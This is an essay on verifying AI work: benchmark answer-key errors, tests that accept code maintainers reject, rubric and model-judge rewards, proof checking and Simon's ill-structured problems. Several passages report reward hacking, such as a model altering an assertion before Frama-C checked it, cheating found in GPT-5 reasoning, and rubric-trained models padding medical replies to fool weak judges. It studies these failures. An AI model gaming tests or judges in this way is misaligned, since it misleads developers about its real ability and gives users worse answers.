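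Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that all models' scores rose while their ranking stayed similar. The rise suggests that errors in the old version's answer key had mostly caused it to reject correct answers. This would have mattered little when the benchmark was new, because models then rarely answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Which tasks the auditors reviewed closely | Faulty tasks | Share of the benchmark |
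|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 that o3 didn't consistently solve | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | The whole benchmark, first with AI help | 147 | 42% |

Benchmark builders make this problem worse when they keep only the tasks that models fail. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks are broken so that every model fails them, and a good model solves 90 percent of the other 950. It fails 95 sound tasks and 50 broken ones. If the builder keeps these 145 as the "hard" set, 34 percent of the set is broken, compared with 5 percent of the candidates.

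### Code that passes but that maintainers reject

Even a sound test may check less than the user needs. Open-source software projects offer a way to measure this, because their maintainers decide whether to merge each proposed change, called a pull request, into the main code.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real coding tasks in its *Research Update* (2025). The model's code passed tests written by the projects' maintainers 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge as it stood. The usual reasons were missing tests, poor formatting and poor code quality.

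The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was larger and used real maintainers as reviewers. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models without being told who wrote each one. They either accepted the pull request or asked for changes and gave a reason.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68 percent. So the human verifiers were unreliable too, or at least stricter than their predecessors. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50 percent. This assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI submission as a good human one.

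After the adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their work than when the automatic tests did, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code: it didn't solve the reported problem, it solved the problem but broke other parts of the program, or it worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are clear false acceptances, since the tests were supposed to catch such faults. The third is a question of validation, because the tests never covered readability, which matters a great deal to people who have to maintain a program for years.

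Estimates of how much work a model can do differ widely depending on whether they use test results or maintainers' judgments. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because the tasks, which come from SWE-bench Verified, cover only a narrow range of lengths.

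The models had only one try, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. Newer models may also do better. METR found only weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, and that evidence disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best at their release.

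METR also had maintainers review failed submissions for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, which looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, even if no model had written one. If a test is unfair and the model's code is also wrong, only OpenAI would count the problem. Neither sample was random. OpenAI chose problems where it expected trouble, and METR's 27 came from a pilot study and a later check.

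Automatic checks can be even less reliable when they check a single answer and people then rely on the tool that produced it. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied AI agents that write small tools, such as a decoder for an unusual file format, and keep them for later tasks. The agents, all based on Claude Haiku 4.5, completed about a third of their tasks. Their tools ran without crashing, and the checks on the agents' answers revealed no problems with the tools. The researchers then ran 222 of the tools on five or six hidden inputs each, and 215 got every one wrong.

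The human-written reference tools for the benchmark passed all the hidden tests, so the tests could be passed. This doesn't quite show that the tests were fair, because the function in the "get_annotation" problem also passed its own tests. But writing a tool that works only on the given example is a fairly common programming mistake, and testing the tool on that example can't reveal it.

### Optimising against a check

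The calculation with 1,000 programs used a fixed false acceptance rate of 10 percent. That rate can rise once a developer trains a model on the test's results, because the model learns to produce whatever passes, correct or not.

On the harder task, 19 correct programs and 98 wrong ones passed, and RLVR rewards all 117 equally. Suppose training makes both kinds eight times as common. Out of 1,000 new programs, 936 would pass, but only 152 of those would be correct. The developer would see the pass rate rise from 12 to 94 percent, while the true success rate would be only about 15 percent. In real training, the two kinds don't increase this evenly. A trick that works on hundreds of tasks may spread much faster than the ability to solve any one of them.

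In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) asks task designers to check whether an agent can get the reward without doing the task, and cites a collection of 331 environments where this is possible. The model that changed an assertion before Frama-C checked it had found a way to do this. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), a pre-release AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

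When evaluators catch a model cheating, they have to decide how to score it. Say a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. If the evaluators count cheating as failure, it scores 50 percent. If they count it as success, it scores 80 percent. If they exclude those tasks, it scores 50 out of 70, or 71 percent. The first method may underrate the model, which might have solved some of the 30 tasks honestly. The second overrates the model's ability to do the tasks properly, though it might suit someone who wants to measure how well the model breaks rules. The third is accurate only if the model would have done as well on the excluded tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard.

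Employers had a version of this problem long before AI developers did. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed it in 1991, in a model of a worker who divides her effort between several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. Take two tasks, and let t₁ be her effort on the measured one and t₂ her effort on the other. In the simplest case, she cares only about her total effort, which costs her C(t₁ + t₂), and she doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work without a bonus. If the employer adds a bonus of β for each unit of measured effort, her payoff is

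salary + βt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂).

An hour on the first task is as tiring as an hour on the second but earns her β more, so she gives up the second task completely, however small the bonus is. With a plain salary, she has no reason to neglect either task, so she may as well divide her time as the employer would like. If some variety makes work less tiring, she will shift only part of her effort, but a higher bonus for the measured task still draws effort away from the other.

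Holmström and Milgrom argued that paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores might lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They also argued that a fixed salary can be better even when an employer can measure part of the job accurately.

If a tidy program and a messy one both pass the tests, RLVR rewards them equally. If the tidy version takes more steps to write, and so has more chances to go wrong, training will tend to favour the messy one. This could explain some of the badly written code that maintainers rejected in METR's study, although the study didn't examine how training had affected the code.

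An employer or a developer can respond by measuring more of the job. For instance, adding a readability score would reward the model for writing readable code, but it would also reward code that scores well and is hard to read. In the economists' terms, the new measure helps only to the extent that effort to raise it is also effort toward what the employer wanted.

### Criteria for a good benchmark task

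Designers can prevent many of these errors before anyone uses a benchmark. Bercovich's *Good Benchmarks* lists seven requirements for tasks, based on hundreds that volunteers wrote or reviewed for Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line work. A task should be verifiable, well specified, solvable, difficult for a good reason, and realistic enough that a professional would recognise it as part of the job. It should also be scored on the outcome rather than the method, and be robust, meaning it behaves the same on different computers and in different years.

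For the second requirement, he offers a rough test. Two experts each write a verifier from the task description. If the description is good enough, any answer that passes one verifier will also pass the other.

"Sort these customers by surname" would fail because one expert's verifier would put Anna van Dyke under V and the other's would put her under D, so neither would accept the other's list. The description needs another sentence specifying which letter to use. The "get_annotation" problem also fails, because a second engineer working from the description alone would be very unlikely to test for a function with that name.

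The two-expert test finds ambiguity, but it can't show that the task is the right one. Two engineers given the same bridge specification would write the same load test, even if the bridge was in the wrong place. Bercovich similarly argues that the long lists of requirements AI systems write for tasks can be well specified and still wrong.

In his experience, narrow tests often come from designers who solve the task first and then build the verifier around their own solution. He suggests checking for this by temporarily telling the agent which method to use and adding hints. If the agent then passes, the verifier at least accepts solutions that use that method. If a well-guided agent still fails, the problem is probably in the verifier. He also advises designers to be suspicious when several agents give the same wrong answer, since the mistake may be in the answer key.

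Some task writers make an easy task hard by deleting information from the description until models fail. Bercovich objects that such tasks measure guessing. If restoring one sentence turns a very hard task into a very easy one, the task only tested whether the agent knew what that sentence said.

Bercovich wants tasks to be both realistic and precisely specified, but these goals conflict because people seldom write out precise requirements before they hand over work. When an instruction permits several reasonable approaches, the designer can either make the verifier accept all of them or tighten the instruction. Bercovich says that tightening the instruction is usually simpler, because verifiers are the hard part. But a tighter instruction also removes some of the judgement that the agent would need in a real job.

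### What the filter removes

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to make tasks in office and desktop software checkable. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, such as browsers, spreadsheets and drawing programs. For each application, an AI system wrote checking programs that read files, settings and other internal data instead of the screen. An average task has about seven checks.

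The checking programs had passed their own tests, but when the researchers tried them on 450 simple practice tasks, 76 exposed a mistake in the checking. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of these. On 120 other tasks, the repaired programs agreed with human reviewers on 113, while a language model that judged from screenshots and the agent's record of its actions agreed on 95. If someone types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screen looks almost right, but a program that reads the file will detect the error.

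Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks because a program couldn't fully check them. Most of the difficulty was visual. In a diagramming application, for example, a program can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist but may be unable to check whether the arrow appears to connect them as the user intended.

The loss of seventeen tasks out of about a thousand understates how much the process favoured checkable work. When the researchers looked for gaps in the benchmark's coverage, they had already given priority to those with a reliable way to verify the result. A task can also pass the filter because its goal has been narrowed to something checkable. For example, a designer could turn the realistic request "Prepare slides for the sales meeting" into a request for eight slides with a title on each and last quarter's figures on the third. An agent could meet all of those requirements with slides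 that would not persuade the customer to buy.

Bercovich tells designers to reject subjective requests such as "make this game more fun." This is sound advice for anyone who wants a reliable score, but it excludes work that people pay game designers to do. The requirement that tasks not depend on live outside services also excludes work such as following a breaking news story or booking a venue while other people are trying to book it. Grading only the outcome doesn't measure how the agent behaved along the way, such as whether it told the client about a problem or quietly worked around it.

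The filter also tends to remove the conversation in which people settle what they want. OpenAI notes that the reports behind SWE-bench Pro came from collaboration, often with long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. Before a contributor wrote the final tests, people had used those exchanges to settle many details that the original report left open. In the benchmark, the model received the report and the test results but could not ask anyone a question. A human programmer given the "get_annotation" report could have asked the maintainers what to name the function.

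## Can rubrics and judges verify open-ended work?

Benchmark designers can reject a request that no program can check, but doctors, lawyers and game designers have to handle such requests every day. Developers who want AI systems to help with this work need a way to score the results. They usually ask people or language models to judge them, often with a rubric.

### Splitting one judgement into many

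A rubric replaces the question "How good is this reply?" with several smaller ones that a judge can answer yes or no. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the answers with the formula

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Their weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

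Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. Reply A explains how to take the baby's temperature and suggests regular feeds. Reply B says only that a baby under three months with a fever needs to see a doctor urgently. The table shows how both score on a short, invented rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a fever before three months needs urgent care | 1.0 | No | Yes |
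| Explains how to take the temperature | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests regular feeds | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Doesn't recommend aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

If the baby is six weeks old, reply B is far better, but the scores are equal because reply A makes up for the missing warning with two easier points.

Splitting a judgement into separate criteria seems to make judges more reliable. *RubricsTree* (2026) measures how closely automatic grading of health advice agrees with the verdicts of six health experts. It uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. A system of yes-or-no criteria reached 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an existing system that gave overall scores, though the two may have differed in other ways. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether language models used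 as judges preferred an answer that medical practitioners had approved to an altered version of it. Judges of every size did better with a rubric, and the smallest improved most.

### From a judgement to a reward

The simplest way to train a model on open-ended work is to have a judge rate each reply from 1 to 10 and rescale the rating to a reward between 0 and 1. With a rubric, the reward can be the weighted score across its criteria, or the judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall rating.

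In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two replies and picks the better one, which is often easier than putting a number on either. To turn such choices into numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives reply A a score a and reply B a score b such that

probability that a judge prefers A = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If judges prefer reply A to reply B three times out of four, eᵃ is three times eᵇ, so A's score a is higher than B's score b by ln 3, or about 1.1. The reward models used in RLHF learn to predict such scores for new replies.

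GRPO can use any of these rewards, since it only compares each reply with the others in its group. Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of rubric-based training in which the only criterion is whether the answer matches the key. Rubrics can also be combined with answer checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes training in mathematics that penalises spurious reasoning steps, which a final-answer check would miss.

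A rubric can stop being useful once a model learns to satisfy it. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight replies eventually got full marks on 41.2 percent of questions, so the scores no longer showed which reply was best.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Other language models wrote most of the rubrics, which had 7 to 20 criteria each. In one experiment, they compared several training signals using 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. They tested the models on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

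| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Overall rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning reference answers into rubrics added another 4.2. So most of the improvement over plain ratings may have come from giving the judge a good answer to compare with, and someone has to write that answer first.

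HealthBench is also scored with rubrics, so a model that learns to satisfy rubrics will score well whether or not its advice improves. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with definite answers, provides better evidence. Rubric training also raised scores there, by up to 7 percent compared with training on overall ratings.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports training the model Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and testing it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria for each conversation. But it fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians agreed on, which weren't used in training and are mostly about whether a reply gets the main decision right.

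After training, the model wrote replies four times as long as before. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text. Replies that were 42 percent shorter did no better on the physicians' criteria, so length wasn't the whole problem.

To find out what the training had rewarded, the researchers edited the untrained model's replies to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing a reply changed it.

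Their remedy is to group related criteria and award a group's points only if a reply meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, the criteria on urgent care and aspirin could form one group, worth 1.9, and the other two criteria a second, worth 1.0. Reply B would still score 0.66, but reply A would fall to 1.0 / 2.9, or 0.34. The researchers also gave each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. A model trained this way scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Both scores are higher than with ordinary rubric training, but the second is still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

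A worse reply can get a high score because the judge applied the rubric wrongly or because the rubric left something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They trained one model with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a stronger judge (GPT-OSS-120B). Three of the best available models then scored the replies again using the same rubrics.

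At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and measured the share that all three better judges rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger judge. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted replies that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that a reply never made, or accepted content that was only roughly on topic.

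Even the stronger judge didn't ensure better replies. The three reference models preferred the trained model's medical replies 85.8 percent of the time when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's replies 78.4 percent of the time when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points with training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

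The likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the weight in these rubrics rewarded a reply for containing something, and only 8.6 percent concerned being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good reply should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. As with Holmström and Milgrom's worker, effort shifts to whatever is rewarded. But Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for this explanation is correlational, because they didn't retrain the model with differently weighted rubrics.

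In both studies, language models applied the physicians' criteria and compared the replies, so neither study shows that human experts would see the same decline. Mahmoud and colleagues' reference models agreed with human graders on single criteria about as well as human graders agree with each other. The researchers didn't report a similar check for the comparisons made without a rubric, where the decline appeared.

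### Biases that training can exploit

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple model of a judge's mistakes:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so averaging many judgements reduces it. Bias is a consistent preference for something other than quality, such as length, flattery, or a reply's claim to be correct. Averaging doesn't remove bias, and a model in training can learn to produce whatever the judge favours. In *OPD Before RL*, for example, the judge could give high scores to replies that merely claimed to meet the criteria.

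*Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends tracking the scores of both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different family, to detect bias that a model can exploit. If the training judge overrated every reply by the same amount, a model couldn't exploit this, and the bias couldn't make one score rise while the other fell. So when the training judge's score rises and the stronger judge's score falls, the model has probably learned to write replies that the training judge overrates.

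Some evaluators now adjust scores for length. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, uses a length-adjusted score. This discourages padding, but it can also penalise a reply that needs to be long.

In pairwise comparisons, a judge may also favour whichever reply comes first. Researchers can detect this by showing the judge the pair in both orders and checking whether the verdict changes. During training, this bias is less dangerous than a preference for longer replies, because a model can make its replies longer but can't control the order in which they are shown.

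### Experts comparing finished work

The most direct way to judge professional work is to ask professionals. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, did so for OpenAI with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and engineering. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and an expert would need about seven hours for a typical one. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI systems' work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. (The experts could sometimes have guessed anyway, since Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.)

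The best of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* gave GPT-5.5's GDPval score as 84.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.7's as 80.3 percent. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on v2 than its predecessor did, but doesn't give either model's score.

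A win in such a comparison means only that an expert preferred the model's work. Both pieces of work may be unusable or contain the same mistake. The verdict also combines different qualities. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy.

Two experts who judged the same comparison agreed 71 percent of the time, counting half credit when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. That is only 21 percentage points above the 50 percent agreement expected if each had picked a winner by tossing a coin.

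An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, but less often when it judged the work of OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own work. Lu and colleagues found a similar bias when models verified answers that resembled their own. The experts also agreed with each other less often about strong models' work, because it is harder to tell from a professional's. But this doesn't fully explain the grader's lower agreement, because it came closest to the experts' own level of agreement when it judged models from other companies.

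The same concern applies to JobBench, another test of professional work. In Jia, Shi and colleagues' *DataPraxis* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored highest on it with 69.5, ahead of Gemini-3.7-Flash with 57.9 and Kimi-K3 with 57.2. Gemini-3.7-Flash was also the judge, so its second-place score may be slightly inflated.

Jia and colleagues also used rubrics to choose training examples. Several AI agents analysed collections of data and checked one another's findings, and two other models then solved the resulting tasks independently. The researchers built each rubric from the agents' findings and the two models' solutions, and kept only the solutions that passed it. After learning to imitate 5,000 such examples, Qwen3.6-27B improved from 38.5 to 51.9 on JobBench. A program can recalculate many of the findings, so these rubrics are closer to answer keys than most rubrics, such as one for a eulogy,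 which couldn't draw on this kind of evidence.

### Judging a proof line by line

Mathematical proofs test model judges more cleanly, because mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a step is valid. Lean can check a proof conclusively, but only after someone has translated it into Lean's language. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models check proofs written in ordinary prose.

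Hard2Verify uses 200 of the solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58 percent of the steps were correct.

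Pandit and colleagues asked 29 models to mark the same steps. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps that a model accepts and the share of wrong steps that it rejects. A model that accepts everything scores 50 percent. GPT-5 scored 86.5 percent and GPT-OSS-120B scored 78.1 percent, but Llama-3.3-70B scored only 54.3 percent. Llama's score and another average in the paper imply that it accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps and caught about 10 percent of the wrong ones.

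The weaker models mostly failed by accepting nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the model checking the solution accepted the step without comment. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they passed replies that met half of a criterion.

Letting a model reason for longer improved its marking, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 of its quick judgements made almost no difference. This would be expected if the model's errors come mostly from bias, because voting only removes random errors.

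Pandit and colleagues also compared how often the three models that wrote the solutions got their own steps right with how often they marked those steps correctly. The second figure was usually higher. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving, but it is weak evidence. A model that marked every step "correct" would agree with the mathematicians on exactly the steps it had got right, so its two figures would be equal. For its second figure to be higher, a model only has to flag more wrong steps than right ones.

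The strongest models of 2026 are much better at mathematics than any of these 29. They are probably better at checking proofs too, since the better verifiers were generally better at solving hard problems.

### A ceiling on reliability

Better judges may not help if the task doesn't determine what a good answer is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) uses information theory to argue that every task has a "reliability ceiling" that no model can exceed, however large.

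Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, and each bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the wanted answer before anyone has read the prompt, and I(X;Y) the part of it that the prompt removes. The ceiling is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

Majumdar divides the rest into a resolvable gap, which further context would close, and a subjective gap, which no information can close because the right answer has no fixed value:

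1 − R* = resolvable gap + subjective gap.

For example, a wedding invitation might be in French or English, for noon or the evening, and plain or playful. If all eight versions are equally likely, there are 3 bits of uncertainty. The prompt specifies French. The venue is booked for the evening, but the model hasn't been given the booking. The choice between plain and playful is a matter of taste.

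| Information available | Versions left | Bits settled | Share of uncertainty settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt | 4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Prompt and booking | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Prompt, booking and taste | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The ceiling here is 1/3, and the two gaps are 1/3 each. If the model could look up the booking, the ceiling would rise to 2/3. These shares aren't success rates. A model with only the prompt has four versions left to pick from, so it is right a quarter of the time. If it also has the booking, it is right half the time.

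The proof that no model can beat the ceiling depends on the model receiving only the prompt. Processing the prompt can lose information about what the user wanted, but it can't add any.

Which of the two kinds a gap belongs to depends on what people can tell the model. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as resolvable context, so if the couple already know they want a playful invitation, asking them one question closes the last gap. The gap is subjective only if there is nothing definite to find out, for instance because the couple haven't formed a preference or each guest would prefer something different.

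One objection is that many tasks have a huge number of acceptable answers and are still easy to check. A sorting program can be written in countless ways, so the prompt leaves great uncertainty about the exact text, but a proof can establish that a given version sorts correctly. Majumdar answers this by treating equivalent answers as one. If every program that sorts correctly counts as the same answer, no uncertainty remains and the ceiling is 1. Similarly, if the couple would be equally happy with a plain or a playful invitation, those versions count as one and only 2 bits of uncertainty remain. The ceiling is then 1/2 with the prompt alone and 1 with the booking.

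This answers the objection, but it requires someone to already know which answers are equivalent. The specification settles that for the sorting program, but the client and architect of a house are still trying to work out whether two designs are equally good. We therefore can't use the ceiling to tell whether a task is checkable, because calculating it requires a test for acceptable answers.

A high ceiling doesn't make checking practical either. Majumdar calls a task "fully verifiable" if the prompt determines the answer. That would include finding the best move in chess, even though computers usually can't confirm that a move is the best.

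Majumdar also finds that on most existing writing benchmarks, the best models score close together and well below the maximum, whereas top scores are nearly perfect on the mathematics benchmarks where progress has levelled off. The theory predicts this pattern, but unreliable judges or faulty tasks could also produce it. Errors in FrontierMath, for instance, held down every model's score until Epoch AI corrected them.

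### What expert disagreement measures

If experienced professionals agree only 71 percent of the time, the remaining differences may be a matter of taste, but expert disagreement may not be a reliable measure of the subjective gap.

But that figure is possible with no subjective gap or with a large one. Leaving ties aside, suppose there is no gap because every comparison in GDPval has a right answer, and each expert independently finds it 82 percent of the time. Two experts then agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or about 0.70. Now suppose the gap is large because only 42 percent of comparisons have a clear winner and the rest depend on tastes that divide experts evenly. If the experts never make a mistake, they agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is 42 + 29 = 71 percent.

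Letting experts explain their verdicts to each other and then decide again can help separate oversights from differences in preference. An accountant who learns that she overlooked a wrong total will probably change her mind, but one who prefers a shorter report may not. Disagreement measured before such a discussion therefore probably exaggerates the subjective gap. The maintainers in METR's study, who rejected some human code that their projects had already merged, may have differed from their predecessors for both reasons.

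Agreement among experts can also be misleading. Those who trained at the same schools may share a mistake or a fashion, and a rubric based on their consensus will include it.

### Who wrote the rubric?

A rubric's author decides which criteria to include and how much each one counts. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes its own test for medical AI, criticises HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its criteria without explaining why one matters more than another. GAPS instead derives criteria automatically from published clinical guidelines. This makes the criteria easier to trace, but the rubric then relies on the judgement of the committees that wrote the guidelines.

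*PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate published AI research, asked the original researchers to help validate its rubrics. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes each rubric as a tree of weighted yes-or-no criteria, which a language model marks. A branch on the experiments might divide into branches on the data, the code and the results, so that an agent gets partial credit for incomplete work. The original researchers know what they did, so their help makes it less likely that a rubric misdescribes their methods. But a sceptical reader might care more about whether the result holds on new data, and could write a different rubric for the same paper.

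A high rubric score shows agreement with whoever wrote the rubric, to the extent that the judge applies it correctly. When a language model writes the rubric from a reference answer, as in most of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the score shows agreement with that model's reading of the answer. This can still be very useful. For example, a parent with a feverish baby has good reason to want a reply that meets physicians' criteria. It is harder to say whose criteria a eulogy should meet, or who should decide whether a game has become more fun.

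## How does a vague problem become one that can be checked?

Someone has to decide what good work would be before anyone can write a rubric or a specification. When a family wants a house or a city wants less crime, nobody has yet decided this in enough detail to write a test. Simon (1973) argued that people turn a vague problem into checkable ones a piece at a time, using the same methods that solve puzzles. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that no test can ever show that a solution to a public policy problem is correct.

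### Six marks of a well-structured problem

McCarthy's definition of a problem required only a test. Simon thought "well structured" could not be formally defined. He listed six characteristics that people had proposed, and called a problem well structured to the extent that it has them. Most concern the "problem space", which consists of all the situations a solver might reach or consider and the moves between them. In a Sudoku, each partly filled grid is a situation and writing in a digit is a move.

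The table gives the six marks and summarises how Simon's three main examples fare.

| Mark | Finding a proof in logic | Playing a game of chess | Designing a house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There is a definite test and a mechanical way to apply it | Yes, with a proof checker | Only in principle | No |
| 2. A problem space covers the start, the goal and everything between | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| 3. It covers every move the solver might consider, legal or not | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
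| 4. It covers everything the solver might learn about the problem | No, if she may borrow ideas from elsewhere | No, for the same reason | No |
| 5. It predicts exactly what each action does in the world | Always, since no action in the world is involved | No, since the opponent may surprise her | No |
| 6. All this takes a practicable amount of computation and search | Usually | No | No |

Simon found that proving a theorem in formal logic can fail the fourth mark of a well-structured problem, even though it looks like a perfect example of one. A person looking for a proof may reason about the logic from outside, try a truth table, or notice that an old proof of another theorem has a similar shape. The problem is ill structured if the rules allow whatever occurs to her, but it may become too hard to solve if they keep it well structured by forbidding any resource not listed in advance.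 Simon added that ingenuity generally requires stepping outside the original problem space.

None of this affects how a proof is checked. Lean accepts a valid proof whether its author found it by search or by analogy. Finding a proof can therefore be a well-posed task, because it has a test, even if it lacks some of Simon's other marks.

Chess is also hard to fit to the first mark, because programs have to rely on approximate scores, and to the fifth, because the opponent may reply unexpectedly. The program then has to work on a different position and can't take its move back. Simon concluded that choosing a single move may be a well-structured problem, but that playing a whole game means continually redefining the problem.

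Herbert Simon concluded that it is "not exaggerating much" to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured problems "that have been formalized for problem solvers". A newspaper Sudoku, for example, is well structured because somebody else chose the rules and the clues before the reader saw it.

Critics of early AI said that people did the real thinking when they formulated a problem, and left the machine only the drudgery. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell replied that if this were true, someone who worked through ten similar puzzles would find only the first one a problem, since she could reuse her formulation for the other nine. But the later puzzles in a book of Sudokus still take work. Simon did concede that much of the effort of solving problems goes into giving them structure.

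### An architect at work

Simon's architect begins with very few constraints. The client has mentioned a budget and either the size of the family or the number of rooms. Simon says the architect will multiply the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Further conversation adds some detail, but the goals are still far from complete.

Thinking about the task then reminds the architect of other things to settle early, such as the features of the lot, the number of storeys, the style and the materials. She divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electrical systems. Simon took this idea from Walter Reitman, who had studied a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue. The composer started with only one firm requirement, that the result be a fugue, and added the other constraints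 as he worked.

When the architect reaches the heating, she recalls or looks up more requirements. In Simon's example, the system should keep the house at 70 °F when the temperature outside is −5 °F, a difference of 75 degrees. She also looks up how much heat the walls let through. Suppose they cover 2,000 square feet, and each square foot loses 0.1 British thermal units (BTU) of heat per hour for each degree of difference. The walls then lose

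2,000 × 0.1 × 75 = 15,000 BTU per hour,

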